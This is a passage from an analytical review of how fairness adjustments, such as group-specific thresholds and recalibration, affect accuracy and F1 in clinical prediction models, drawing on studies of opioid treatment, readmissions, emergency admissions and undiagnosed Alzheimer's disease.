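| Staying over 180 days, group-specific thresholds | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.626 | 0.563 |
| Staying over 180 days, reweighing | 0.32, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.18 | 0.658 | 0.428 |
| Staying over 180 days, constrained training | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.657 | 0.425 |

For early departure, none of the three methods changed accuracy by as much as 0.01, and thresholds raised F1 a little. F1 and accuracy diverged more clearly for logistic regression, where F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.67 while accuracy fell from 0.610 to 0.603.

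The rise in F1 is weak evidence of a better classifier, because more than half of all patients left treatment early. A program that flagged every patient would have an F1 of 0.70, higher than any value in the table. Newly flagged patients raise F1 here if more than about 32% of them (half the current F1) leave early, so almost any rule that flags more people will raise it. If only 5% of patients left early and logistic regression had the same error rates, the same adjustment would have lowered F1 from 0.135 to 0.119, a loss of 12%.

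The results for staying in treatment over 180 days suggest that parity itself required little loss of accuracy. Constrained training brought the two groups within a percentage point of each other on both rates and lowered accuracy by 0.002. Adjusting thresholds achieved about the same parity but lowered accuracy by 0.032, because it also flagged far more people in both groups. That pattern is consistent with a tool that maximizes balanced accuracy, which rose from 0.60 to 0.63, though Wang and colleagues say only that the tool minimizes a classification error.

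### Where both groups got worse, and where they did not

Wang and colleagues warn that thresholds often narrowed gaps by worsening both the false positive and the true positive rates of every group. Their tables by race only partly support this. In five of the eight comparisons (the neural network on early departure, and all four models on staying over 180 days), false positive rates rose for both Black and White patients, but so did true positive rates. The program flagged more people, so it found more true cases and raised more false alarms.

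For early departure, adjusting the boosted trees' thresholds instead shifted flags from Black to White patients. Across the whole cohort, the adjusted model would correctly flag about 5,900 fewer Black patients who left early and 10,900 more White patients who did. It would also falsely flag about 4,300 fewer Black patients and 10,100 more White patients.

The study does show levelling down, but across age groups. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the logistic regression model across three age groups, the share of early leavers it found fell in every group, from 62%, 60% and 74% to between 55% and 56%. Over the whole cohort, the adjusted model found about 11,700 fewer leavers and raised 6,100 fewer false alarms. F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.60. This goes further than option 3 in the invented hospital, where only the better-served group did worse.

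In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to results of this kind. A hospital that equalizes cancer screening by missing more cancers in the better-served group makes some patients worse off and helps nobody. They argue that fairness methods end up doing this by default, because the usual measures reflect only the size of the gap. A model that finds 55% of the patients who stop treatment in every age group gets the same perfect fairness score as one that finds 75%. They call the underlying assumption strict egalitarianism, which treats equality as worth having regardless of how well anyone does.

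One egalitarian reply is that levelling down can be better in one respect and still worse overall. Someone who values equality can count unequal detection rates as a reason for change without accepting that 11,700 people should be missed to equalize them. This is a fair philosophical answer, but it gives a clinic no way to judge when that reason is strong enough.

Another reply is that the clinic owes each group parity even if achieving it benefits nobody. On this view, which philosophers call deontic egalitarianism, an unequal distribution is objectionable because of how it came about, for instance because the clinic chose a rule that serves one group worse without a good reason. But a clinic can usually correct the rule in more than one way, and the duty to treat groups equally is no reason to choose the way that finds fewer patients. Constrained training on the same data found more patients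 of both races who left treatment than adjusting thresholds did, though with more false alarms.

The most important reply for opioid treatment is that if a flag brings suspicion, or extra trips to the clinic to take doses under supervision, distributing those burdens fairly has value even when the total does not fall. A rule that wrongly flags 57% of one group and 30% of another also signals to staff and patients that the clinic expects less of the first group. Narrowing the difference weakens that signal, which benefits the over-flagged group in a way that error rates do not measure.

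The neural network's results show the limit of this argument. After adjustment, the chance of wrongly flagging a patient who would have stayed in treatment rose from 57% to 67% for Black patients and from 29% to about 47% for White patients. The ratio between the groups fell from 2.0 to 1.4, but this is progress only if one gives great weight to the comparison between groups, because the error became more common in both.

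Limited capacity also complicates the levelling-down objection. A clinic with 100 counselling places can give more to one group only by giving fewer to another, so when one group loses places another gains them, which is not levelling down. Most of these adjustments assume that places are unlimited. Race-specific thresholds raised the share of patients flagged by logistic regression from 51% to 67%, and Wang and colleagues note that many programmes cannot give intensive follow-up to everyone.

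Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates in place of parity. A clinic could require the model to flag at least 60% of the patients in each group who leave treatment early. The boosted trees already flag 79% of Black patients who leave early but only 56% of White patients who do. Applying the adjusted rule to a random two thirds of White patients, and the original rule to everyone else, would raise the White rate to 60%, with a White false positive rate of 35%. No Black patient would lose a flag, and F1 would be 0.648 and accuracy 0.628, both slightly better than under parity. However, 57% of the Black patients who did not leave early would still be flagged. If the flag is a burden, the clinic needs a maximum false positive rate instead, and meeting it means flagging fewer Black patients who are about to leave.

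### An unneeded phone call or a judgement

Whether the flag is a burden depends on what the clinic does with it. Wang and colleagues list reminders, early counselling, help with transport and peer coaching as possible responses. A patient who gets one of these unnecessarily loses little, so a clinic that offers them should worry mainly about failing to flag patients who will drop out. Wang and colleagues also list closer supervision of dosing for unstable patients, and warn of stigma and negative perceptions. A note in the record that a patient will probably drop out could make staff less willing to invest effort in that patient, so a false alarm might make dropout more likely.

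*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) draws on political philosophy to ask whether fairness means an equal chance of a benefit or the least harm to the worst off. For the boosted trees, the adjusted thresholds are better by the second standard, whether a flag brings help or is a judgement. If it brings help, the worst-off group is White patients who left treatment. The model now finds 62% of them instead of 56%, and no group has a lower rate. If it is a judgement, the worst-off group is Black patients who stayed, and their false positive rate falls from 57% to 38%. The adjustment harms a different group in each case. If flags bring help, the share of Black patients who left treatment and get that help falls by 17 points. If flags are judgements, the false positive rate for White patients who stayed rises by 7 points.

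The label also makes false positives harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues define early departure as leaving by choice or losing contact, because outreach might prevent it. Everyone else counts as a negative, including patients who were expelled for breaking clinic rules, went to jail, or died. Flagging one of these patients counts as a false positive, although many of them may have needed help as much as those who dropped out. If clinics expel one group more often than another, part of the gap in false positive rates comes from that difference.

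The meaning of an error is reversed for this outcome, where a false positive is a patient whom the model expects to stay beyond 180 days but who leaves sooner. A clinic that reserved outreach for patients the model expected to leave would miss these people. Before adjustment, the boosted trees made this error for 12% of White patients and 27% of Black patients who left within 180 days. After adjustment, the rates were 37% and 38%. Across the cohort, the adjustment would lead such a clinic to miss about 53,000 more people.

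## Health-expenditure data and the separate cost of moving the threshold

Wang and colleagues predicted who would stay in opioid treatment. Most of the accuracy they lost by using group-specific thresholds came from flagging more people, not from enforcing parity. Many published losses combine these two effects.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Nithin Narla trained three kinds of model with default settings to predict which people used a lot of medical care, using 15,830 records from the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. Dang and colleagues also used this survey in their comparison of seven methods. Narla then ran Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer twice on each model, once to equalize selection rates between racial groups and once to equalize odds.

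| Model | Gap in selection rates, before and after demographic parity | Equalized odds gap, before and after equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.069, 0.013 | 0.034, 0.030 |
| Random forest | 0.089, 0.253 | 0.053, 0.071 |
| Boosted trees | 0.092, 0.013 | 0.056, 0.039 |

Accuracy fell by 0.071 to 0.133, depending on the model. Taken at face value, the results imply that a health service would lose 7 to 13 points of accuracy to remove a gap of 7 to 9 points, and that with a random forest the gap would nearly triple instead. Narla identifies two flaws in the experiment that make both conclusions doubtful.

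### A change of objective along with the constraint

Before the adjustment, the models flagged people at the default threshold, which for a calibrated score is also the best threshold for accuracy. ThresholdOptimizer then chose the thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy while satisfying parity. When an outcome is uncommon, the thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy are much lower, so the adjusted models would have flagged many more people even without a parity constraint. In option 4 of the invented hospital, the switch from accuracy to balanced accuracy caused almost all of the fall in F1. Narla did not run a model that maximizes balanced accuracy without the constraint, which would be needed to separate the effect of the switch from the effect of parity on the survey data.

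Narla's results on consumer loans illustrate how far the objective alone can move decisions. Before the demographic parity adjustment, boosted trees predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. Afterward, they predicted it for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile, twice the share who actually defaulted. Flagging 4% of every quartile would have satisfied demographic parity equally well, so parity did not require the increase.

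The unadjusted models were probably close to their best accuracy on the survey data, and the optimizer was not trying to maximize accuracy. The reported accuracy loss of 0.071 to 0.133 should therefore still be a rough upper limit for a rule that maximizes accuracy under the same constraint, and such a rule might lose far less.

Yash Vardhan Tomar measured the same kind of loss in both accuracy and balanced accuracy in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*. The audit covered four prediction tasks on US census data, including income and health insurance coverage, with 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. A threshold program maximized balanced accuracy under equalized odds, while every other method used the default threshold. The program's losses, in percentage points, were:

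| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Worst-served combination of race and sex | 13.3 | 3.2 |

Tomar concludes that much of the worst-served group's 13.3-point loss in accuracy reflects a shift in the threshold rather than real harm to that group. The smaller losses don't isolate the effect of parity either. The 5.7-point loss in balanced accuracy probably understates the effect of equalized odds, because the unadjusted model had not been tuned for that measure and would have scored higher if it had been. The 13.3-point loss probably overstates the effect on accuracy.

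This matters when setting a limit on the permitted loss. One of Tomar's selection rules accepted a method only if its accuracy was within one point of the unadjusted model's. Among the cases where the threshold program narrowed a gap between the races or the sexes by at least a point, 1.7% met that limit. Some of the others might have passed if compared with a model with the same objective.

Clinical teams choose balanced accuracy too. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* describes a version of Fairlearn's optimizer that avoids random decisions by averaging each group's two thresholds into one. It then divides a patient's score by the group's threshold and converts the result x into x/(x + 1), so the threshold becomes 0.5 for every group. A patient with a 12% risk in a group with a 10% threshold gets an adjusted score of 0.55. Staff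 who see only the adjusted score cannot tell how far the threshold has moved, and will greatly overestimate the risk if they read that score as a probability.

### Why a loss of accuracy does not give a loss of F1

Accuracy losses cannot be converted into F1 losses without the counts. Writing E for the number of wrong decisions, FP + FN, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E)

Accuracy determines the number of errors (E) but not the number of true positives (TP). F1 rises if TP grows by a larger factor than E, and falls if TP grows by a smaller factor.

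Boosted trees had an accuracy of 0.859 on the survey data, or 141 errors per 1,000 people. If accuracy then fell by 0.10, they would make 241 errors, 1.7 times as many. Suppose 170 of the 1,000 people are heavy users of care and the adjusted model finds 125 of them, for an F1 of 0.51. The adjustment would have raised F1 from 0.46 if the original model found 60 heavy users, but lowered it from 0.56 if the original found 90. Narla reports neither precision nor recall, so the published loss of accuracy is compatible with either a rise or a fall in F1. Only a model that already found more than 59% of heavy users would be certain to lose F1, because it could not find 1.7 times as many, as it would need to do to keep its F1 from falling.

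### Thresholds fitted on the training records

The random forest's wider gap has a different cause. Narla fitted the thresholds on the same records used to train the models, as the examples in Fairlearn's documentation do. A random forest can come close to memorizing its training data, and this one classified 99.6% of those records correctly. Its scores for new people are much less clear-cut, so thresholds that suit the training records may not suit those scores.

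Suppose that 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are heavy users, and that on the training records the forest scores all heavy users above 0.7 and everyone else below 0.2. The optimizer flags 20% of each group. It can leave group 1's threshold at 0.5, but in group 2 it has to flag another 10% of the group who are not heavy users, which takes a threshold of, say, 0.12. Among new people, many who are not heavy users score between 0.1 and 0.4. The same thresholds might then flag 12% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, a gap of 33 points where the training records showed none.

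Narla checked this by holding back a quarter of the training records from the model and choosing the thresholds on those. The random forest's gap in selection rates then shrank from 0.086 to 0.037. So the apparent harm came from how Narla had fitted the thresholds, and post-processing can narrow the gap for this model. For logistic regression and boosted trees, the held-out thresholds narrowed the gap less than the original ones did, on both the survey and a small set of student records. Those models memorize less, so they gain less from the change, and holding records back leaves fewer for training.

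A hospital that buys its model can avoid the problem by fitting the thresholds on its own past patients, as long as the vendor did not train the model on those patients.

### A comparison that isolates parity

To find the price of parity, a hospital has to change the constraint and nothing else:

1. Train the model on one set of patients, or take the vendor's, and leave its scores alone from then on.
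2. On a second set, find the threshold for each group that maximizes the chosen objective, with no parity requirement.
3. On the same second set, maximize the same objective under the parity constraint, for several sizes of permitted gap.
4. Apply both rules to a third set and calculate the difference in F1, with a confidence interval.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) carried out most of this procedure with accuracy as the objective, using 11,000 models trained on six datasets. Cruz and Hardt call the second step unprocessing because it can turn a model trained to satisfy parity back into an unconstrained one. Unprocessing hardly changed models trained without a constraint. This supports treating the default threshold as a fair baseline when the objective is accuracy, but not when it is balanced accuracy.

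The second step allows each group its own threshold but does not require parity. Separate thresholds can improve performance when the scores are miscalibrated in one group, and the hospital should not credit that gain to the parity constraint.

Keeping the scores fixed matters because fairness methods can change them. On three of the five census tasks, the scores with the highest accuracy after unprocessing came from a model trained with a fairness method. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one would combine the loss from enforcing parity with the gain from better scores.

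Cruz and Hardt also varied the permitted equalized odds gap in steps of 0.01, since one method may appear to lose less performance than another only because it leaves a larger gap. The number of groups affects the comparison too. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four racial groups but only 0.16 when they kept the two largest. When they compared methods at the same gap, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried.

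On the second set of patients, the constrained rule can never perform better than the unconstrained one, because the unconstrained search includes every rule the constrained search could pick. If a study finds that parity improved performance on new patients, the cause must be chance or some other change.

Cruz and Hardt also ran the procedure on the expenditure survey, using 49,075 records from three panels. They tested on the latest panel, which had 15,675 people, but the confidence intervals were still the widest of any of their datasets. They show the trade-off only in a plot, so readers cannot tell exactly how much enforcing parity reduces performance.

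*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* calculates confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which draws random samples of the test patients with replacement and recalculates each measure on every sample. For the overall intervals, the researchers drew 500 samples that preserved the mix of outcomes and races, and for each subgroup they drew 300 that preserved the mix of outcomes. To measure the performance lost to parity, a hospital should apply both rules to every sample and record the difference. Because the two rules agree on most patients, the interval for the difference is usually much narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

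### Clinical studies that come close

Three clinical studies include parts of this comparison, but none includes all of it. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) trained classifiers to detect stigmatizing language in hospital notes and compared their errors on the notes of gender-expansive patients, such as transgender and nonbinary people, with their errors on other patients' notes. In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026) followed 96 people with unstable ankles for two years. In *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of 5,110 people, 4.9% of whom had had a stroke, and an older trial of HIV treatment.

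| Study | Original rule | Adjusted rule | Change in the gap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Thresholds by group, highest accuracy | Thresholds by group, smallest gap in false positive rates | 15.8 to 6.7 points | Accuracy between 82.8% and 83.4% under both rules |
| Hwang and colleagues | One threshold, highest balanced accuracy | Thresholds by sex, highest balanced accuracy | 0.384 to 0.164 | AUROC of 0.807, unaffected by thresholds |
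| Alberola and colleagues (stroke) | One threshold, highest balanced accuracy | Fairlearn's demographic parity thresholds | 39% smaller | Balanced accuracy down 0.002 |

The two accuracy figures that Xue and colleagues report differ by a single note in a test set of about 151, so parity appears to have left accuracy almost unchanged. However, they chose both pairs of thresholds from the model's predictions on its own training notes, the practice that gave misleading results for Narla's random forest. Thresholds that maximize accuracy on training notes may differ noticeably from the best ones for new notes, which would make the loss of accuracy from parity look smaller than it is. The change in the gap also depends on only about 28 test notes that were about gender-expansive patients and free of stigmatizing language, so each false positive adds 3.6 percentage points to that group's rate.

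Hwang and colleagues fitted a single threshold and separate thresholds for each sex on held-out predictions, without imposing parity. Both rules maximized the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which picks the same threshold as balanced accuracy. For a calibrated score, the best threshold within each sex is the prevalence, and 57% of the men but only 28% of the women injured the ankle again. A single threshold therefore suited neither sex. It found 26 of the 28 men who were reinjured and 8 of the 13 women. Separate thresholds narrowed this gap because they fit the objective better.

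A single threshold probably gives a higher F1 than separate thresholds for men and women. The study's main model was well calibrated and had an F1 of 0.71, so by the rule of Lipton and colleagues the best threshold for F1 is about 0.35 for both sexes. The single threshold was typically 0.37. Moving the threshold towards 0.57 for men and 0.28 for women would improve balanced accuracy within each sex but probably lower F1, even without a parity constraint.

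The confidence intervals in this study are very wide. The 95% interval for the equalized odds gap was 0.210 to 0.670 with one threshold and 0.044 to 0.431 with two. Both intervals come from the same 96 people, so their overlap does not rule out a real improvement, but with only 13 reinjured women, any estimate of its size is imprecise.

Alberola and colleagues provide the best evidence for a rare outcome. They chose the unadjusted threshold, 0.06, to maximize balanced accuracy on validation data, so their baseline does not have the flaw in Narla's. The adjustment reduced the combined gap in false positive and false negative rates by 39% while balanced accuracy hardly changed. The comparison may still include a change of model, because the baseline they selected was XGBoost and the leading adjusted version used a random forest. The same problem is clearer in their HIV data, where balanced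 accuracy rose by 0.046 after the adjustment. A parity constraint cannot cause such a gain by itself, and the two versions compared used different kinds of regression. The baseline's error rates in the HIV data also imply that only four women in the test set died.

When the outcome is rare, F1 can rise or fall even if balanced accuracy barely changes. The baseline stroke model found 41 of the 50 strokes among 1,022 test patients, with about 266 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.23. Balanced accuracy would fall by 0.002 if the adjusted model found five more strokes with 101 more false alarms, or five fewer strokes with 93 fewer false alarms. F1 would fall to 0.20 in the first case and rise to 0.28 in the second.

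Alberola and colleagues reject any adjustment that lowers balanced accuracy by more than 0.05. They note that, at the event rates in their data, a drop of 0.05 could mean 0.5 to 0.6 more missed events per 100 patients, or 9 to 10 more false alarms. For the stroke baseline, the missed events would lower F1 from 0.23 to about 0.20, and the false alarms would lower it to 0.18. They describe the limit as a default that users can change, not a clinical rule. The limit is also smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline's balanced accuracy, which had a 95% interval from 0.714 to 0.826.

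## Emergency admissions, readmissions and undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease

Some studies narrow the gaps between groups with almost no loss in performance. If their results hold generally, the large losses in other studies come mostly from poorly chosen objectives, small samples and faulty fitting, and a hospital that avoids those mistakes can achieve parity with little loss in performance. Four clinical studies with more than 50,000 records each seem to support this, though not all of them adjust a finished model, and they pursue different kinds of parity.

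### Admissions from two Boston emergency departments

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, predicted which emergency patients doctors would admit to hospital. They used 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 29.5% of which ended in admission, and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital, 16.3% of which did. They compared groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender, such as Asian women.

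Multicalibration is the only post-processing method of the two tested. It adjusts a trained model's scores. For each combination of group and score band, the program compares the average score with the share of patients admitted. Suppose 200 Asian women in one score band have an average score of 0.35, but doctors admitted 45% of them. The error of 0.10 exceeds the permitted 0.01, so the program raises their scores. It repeats the check until no combination exceeds the limit, skipping those with less than 0.1% of the sample. The other method, fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization, searches during training for models with high balanced accuracy and a low false negative rate in the group with the most missed admissions. The second goal is to help the worst-served group, not to narrow a gap, so making predictions worse for other groups does not help meet it.

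Average AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the unadjusted models' for both methods at both hospitals. Multicalibration reduced the average calibration error within groups from 0.083 to 0.065 at Beth Israel and from 0.111 to 0.080 at the children's hospital. The training method reduced the average false negative rate across groups from 14.2% to 12.5% at Beth Israel and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital. Lett and colleagues conclude that the trade-off with overall accuracy may be negligible in practice.

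The multicalibration result is unsurprising, because correcting a miscalibrated group's scores should raise F1 if it has any effect. When admission rates differ between groups, equalizing error rates usually requires treating patients with the same risk differently. At Beth Israel, doctors admitted 39% of white patients and 14% of Black patients. The study is therefore good evidence that improving calibration lowers F1 little, if at all, but weak evidence of how much equalizing error rates would lower it. The adjusted scores also reproduce any bias in the doctors' decisions, because past admissions are used as the correct labels.

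### What an unchanged AUROC can hide

Lett and colleagues' methods change the scores, not just the thresholds, so they could have lowered AUROC. AUROC remained stable, but this does not rule out two kinds of loss.

Lowering the threshold for all patients could match the improvement in missed admissions while staying on the same ROC curve. On a smooth curve with an AUROC of 0.85, the value at Beth Israel, lowering the threshold until the false negative rate falls from 14.2% to 12.5% raises the false positive rate from about 35% to 38%. Per 1,000 visits, the model finds five more admissions and raises about 21 more false alarms. F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.63, while AUROC stays the same.

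The ROC curve can also drop in only one region. If the true positive rate falls by 20 percentage points where the false positive rate is below 5%, and is unchanged elsewhere, AUROC falls by only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. But if a hospital with the same admission rate as the children's hospital uses a threshold with a 2% false positive rate, and the true positive rate there falls from 50% to 30%, F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.43.

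The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, is better at detecting a dip of this kind. It plots precision against recall, so it leaves out the large number of correctly dismissed patients that keeps false positive rates low. At the children's hospital, the training method lowered AUPRC from 0.67 to 0.64, while multicalibration did not lower it. Precision fell at recalls below 50%, and above that the curves were nearly identical. If the entire loss was below 50% recall, precision there fell by 0.06 on average.

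How much the fall in precision matters depends on how the hospital uses the flags. A hospital that reserves beds only for patients who are almost certain to need one might catch 30% of admissions with a precision of 0.90. If precision fell to 0.84 at the same recall, 16 of every 100 reserved beds would go unused instead of 10, although F1 would only drop from 0.45 to 0.44. A hospital that wants to catch most admissions would notice no difference. The near-identical precision at higher recalls is much stronger evidence of a small loss in F1 than the stable AUROC, because the threshold with the best F1 probably lies at those recalls.

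### Readmission of patients with diabetes

*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* reports that adjusting the model raised macro F1 from 0.514 to 0.546 and reduced the demographic parity gap between racial groups from 0.206 to 0.124. The test data contain 20,203 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, 11.2% of which led to readmission within 30 days.

All the steps behind these gains act before or during training. The researchers added features that record which data are missing, and weighted each training record by its racial group's share of a target population divided by that group's share of the data. This weighting is called "poststratification", a term from survey statistics, and is not post-processing. Every group kept the same threshold of 0.5. The only step at prediction time was a rule that used the adjusted model for the 1% of stays with many missing fields or an unusual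 number of earlier visits, and the ordinary model for the rest. Combining the models this way gave a macro F1 of 0.514 and a gap of 0.205, practically the same as the ordinary model alone.

The gain in macro F1 is also a poor guide to the F1 of readmitted patients. Both models gave the rare outcome extra weight in training, which inflated their scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). It was 0.231 for the ordinary model and 0.213 for the adjusted one, both worse than the 0.099 that would result from giving every patient a score of 11.2%. Because the scores are inflated, 0.5 is a very low threshold in practice, and a model with lower scores flags fewer people.

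The study's main results do not include the overall true and false positive rates, but for each model the table shows one pair consistent with both its AUROC and its macro F1.

| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates (illustrative) | 0.55, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.22 |
| Readmissions found, of 2,254 | 1,240 | 902 |
| False alarms | 6,103 | 3,949 |
| Selection rate | 36% | 24% |
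| F1, readmitted patients | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| F1, other patients | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With these rates, macro F1 rises entirely because the model does better on patients who were not readmitted. F1 for readmitted patients, the score most studies report, falls slightly, and the model misses 338 more readmissions. The lower selection rate would also account for most of the improvement in demographic parity. If every group's selection rate fell by the same third, the gap would shrink from 0.206 to about 0.136, while the ratios between the groups' rates stayed the same.

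The equalized odds ratio worsened from 0.444 to 0.291. In this study the ratio is the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest group's, so it measures equal opportunity. If the model found 60% of readmissions in the best-served group, it would find 27% in the worst-served group before the adjustment and 17% after it. The intervals are wide (0.222 to 0.685 and 0.097 to 0.545) because some groups had few readmissions.

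AUROC fell too, from 0.648 to 0.640, and the researchers say their new analysis did not reproduce an earlier manuscript's claim that accuracy and fairness both improved. On a second dataset, synthetic Medicare claims with 9.6% readmissions, macro F1 rose slightly, from 0.575 to 0.583, but the demographic parity gap grew from 0.693 to 0.730. The study provides only weak evidence that reweighting causes little loss of performance, and no evidence that this is true of post-processing.

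### Cutoffs matched to expected cases

Alzheimer's disease often goes undiagnosed, especially in some groups. African Americans are almost twice as likely as white Americans to have the disease but only 34% more likely to have a diagnosis in Medicare claims. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for missed cases in the records of 97,403 UCLA Health patients aged 65 to 90, of whom 4,250 had a diagnosis.

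Ordinary training would treat everyone without a diagnosis as healthy. Tran and colleagues instead treated these patients as unlabelled. They first picked out patients who were very unlikely to have the disease, then labelled the most likely remaining patients as positive until each group's share matched population estimates, and trained an XGBoost model on the result. Only the last step is post-processing. It sets a cutoff for each racial or ethnic group so that

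number flagged in the group = number of expected cases in the group

They call this group benefit equality. Their calculation also counts patients with a diagnosis on both sides, which doesn't affect whether the two sides match.

Tran and colleagues rejected demographic parity because Alzheimer's disease is not equally common in the two groups. Among people over 65, its estimated prevalence is 18.6% for African Americans and 10% for white people. With 1,000 patients in each group, cutoffs matched to prevalence would flag 186 African American and 100 white patients. Demographic parity with the same total would flag 143 in each group, so even a perfect ranking would miss 43 African American patients who have the disease and flag 43 white patients who don't.

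If the number flagged (TP + FP) equals the number of cases (TP + FN), false positives equal false negatives, so precision, sensitivity and F1 are all equal. The published results fit this closely. The table compares the new model with an ordinary one trained on the same kind of records, whose single cutoff maximized the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. The F1 scores are calculated from the published sensitivity and precision.

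| Group | Ordinary model, one cutoff (sensitivity, precision) | F1 | New model, matched cutoffs (sensitivity, precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45, 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 |
| African American | 0.51, 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Latino | 0.52, 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77 |
| East Asian | 0.39, 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77 |

Most of this improvement comes from the new training method. Tran and colleagues also tested the effect of the cutoffs alone by holding the model fixed. Matched cutoffs raised the ordinary model's sensitivity to between 0.57 and 0.62. Precision must then be about equal to sensitivity, so F1 was also about 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.54 to 0.63 under the single cutoff. The model therefore detected many more cases in every group with almost no loss in F1, because the original cutoff had flagged far fewer people than were expected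 to be ill.

The new model had less to gain from matched cutoffs because its single cutoff counted only 5% too many cases among white patients and 5% too few among East Asian patients. Switching to matched cutoffs changed F1 by only about 0.02 in either group, and sensitivity fell five points among white patients with no gain in precision. The adjustment was larger for African American and Latino patients, among whom the single cutoff had overcounted cases by 13% and 15%.

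These F1 scores are probably too high. No one had examined the unlabelled patients, so Tran and colleagues counted a case as confirmed if the record contained a dementia drug or a related diagnosis, such as memory loss. The model used some of the same diagnoses as inputs. Memory loss was its second most important input, and a code for memory loss was the only evidence for 44.6% of the confirmed cases. When they stopped accepting that code as evidence, sensitivity fell to between 0.59 and 0.68 and precision to between 0.53 and 0.67. This problem has less effect on comparisons between two cutoffs on the same model.

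The expected number of cases is also a choice, and it affects the cutoffs. Based on diagnoses and the related evidence, Tran and colleagues expected 21.5% of African American patients and 18.7% of white patients to be cases, a ratio of 1.15. The population estimates imply a ratio of 1.86. If doctors record memory problems less often in African American patients, the cutoffs will be too strict for them even when the model's counts match the expected counts perfectly. As with demographic parity, a program can also flag the right number of people in each group and still pick the wrong ones.

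### The opioid misuse classifier

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) is often used as an example of what a simple correction can do. It examined a model that identifies opioid misuse from hospital notes, using 1,000 records from the model's development and 53,974 from a second health system. The model missed 32% of Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of white patients who did. The Black patients it missed had higher risk scores for death than those it found.

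The researchers recalibrated the scores after training, which eliminated the gap in false negative rates with minimal changes in the groups' other error rates and no substantial rise in false alarms. Favourable reports were common at the time. Of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported that their method had reduced bias.

Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) are less favourable. In *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, they say that race-specific thresholds and then recalibration by racial group only partially reduced inequities in referrals to treatment and education. The two accounts can both be true, because one is about error rates and the other about what patients received. A model can miss equal shares of both groups while one group still gets fewer referrals. Horsfall and colleagues call such corrections "usually insufficient"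 but give no figures for the remaining inequity, so their conclusion is hard to weigh against the measured change in error rates.

This classifier's performance at different cutoffs makes the small loss in F1 plausible. The sensitivity and precision below come from *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, and F1 is calculated from them.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
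|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.35 raises sensitivity by eight points and leaves F1 unchanged. About 40% of the newly flagged patients misuse opioids, just above half the current F1, which is the share at which flagging more patients has no effect on F1. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers sensitivity by 14 points and F1 by 0.05. If F1 changes with the cutoff in a similar way in each group, lowering the cutoff for the worse-served group can therefore close a sensitivity gap without reducing F1 over a fairly wide range, whereas raising it for the better-served group reduces F1.

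The condition is also rare. The specificity of 0.99, together with the sensitivity and precision at a cutoff of 0.50, implies a prevalence of about 3%. Rarity alone does not cause a large loss in F1 under parity if the classifier raises only about ten false alarms per 1,000 patients.

*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* describes a later classifier for several kinds of substance misuse. Its false negative and false positive rates were similar for Black and white patients, but its precision was lower for Black patients, with 29% of flags wrong compared with 22% for white patients. The model also needed recalibration after the prevalence of misuse changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a hospital that fits separate cutoffs should expect to refit them.

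### Conditions that keep the cost low

In the emergency departments, the scores were miscalibrated within groups, and the adjustment corrected them. The ordinary Alzheimer's model started with a cutoff so strict that loosening it helped every group, and the readmission models started with inflated scores and a default threshold, so a change in the number of people flagged could be mistaken for a benefit of fairness.

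Several of the adjustments were also small. The training method at the children's hospital lowered the average false negative rate by 0.6 percentage points. For Alzheimer's disease, the expected shares ranged only from 18.3% to 21.5%, so the matched cutoffs did not have to differ much between groups. They would have differed much more if the targets had been the population estimates, which range from 7.4% for East Asian patients to 18.6% for African American patients.

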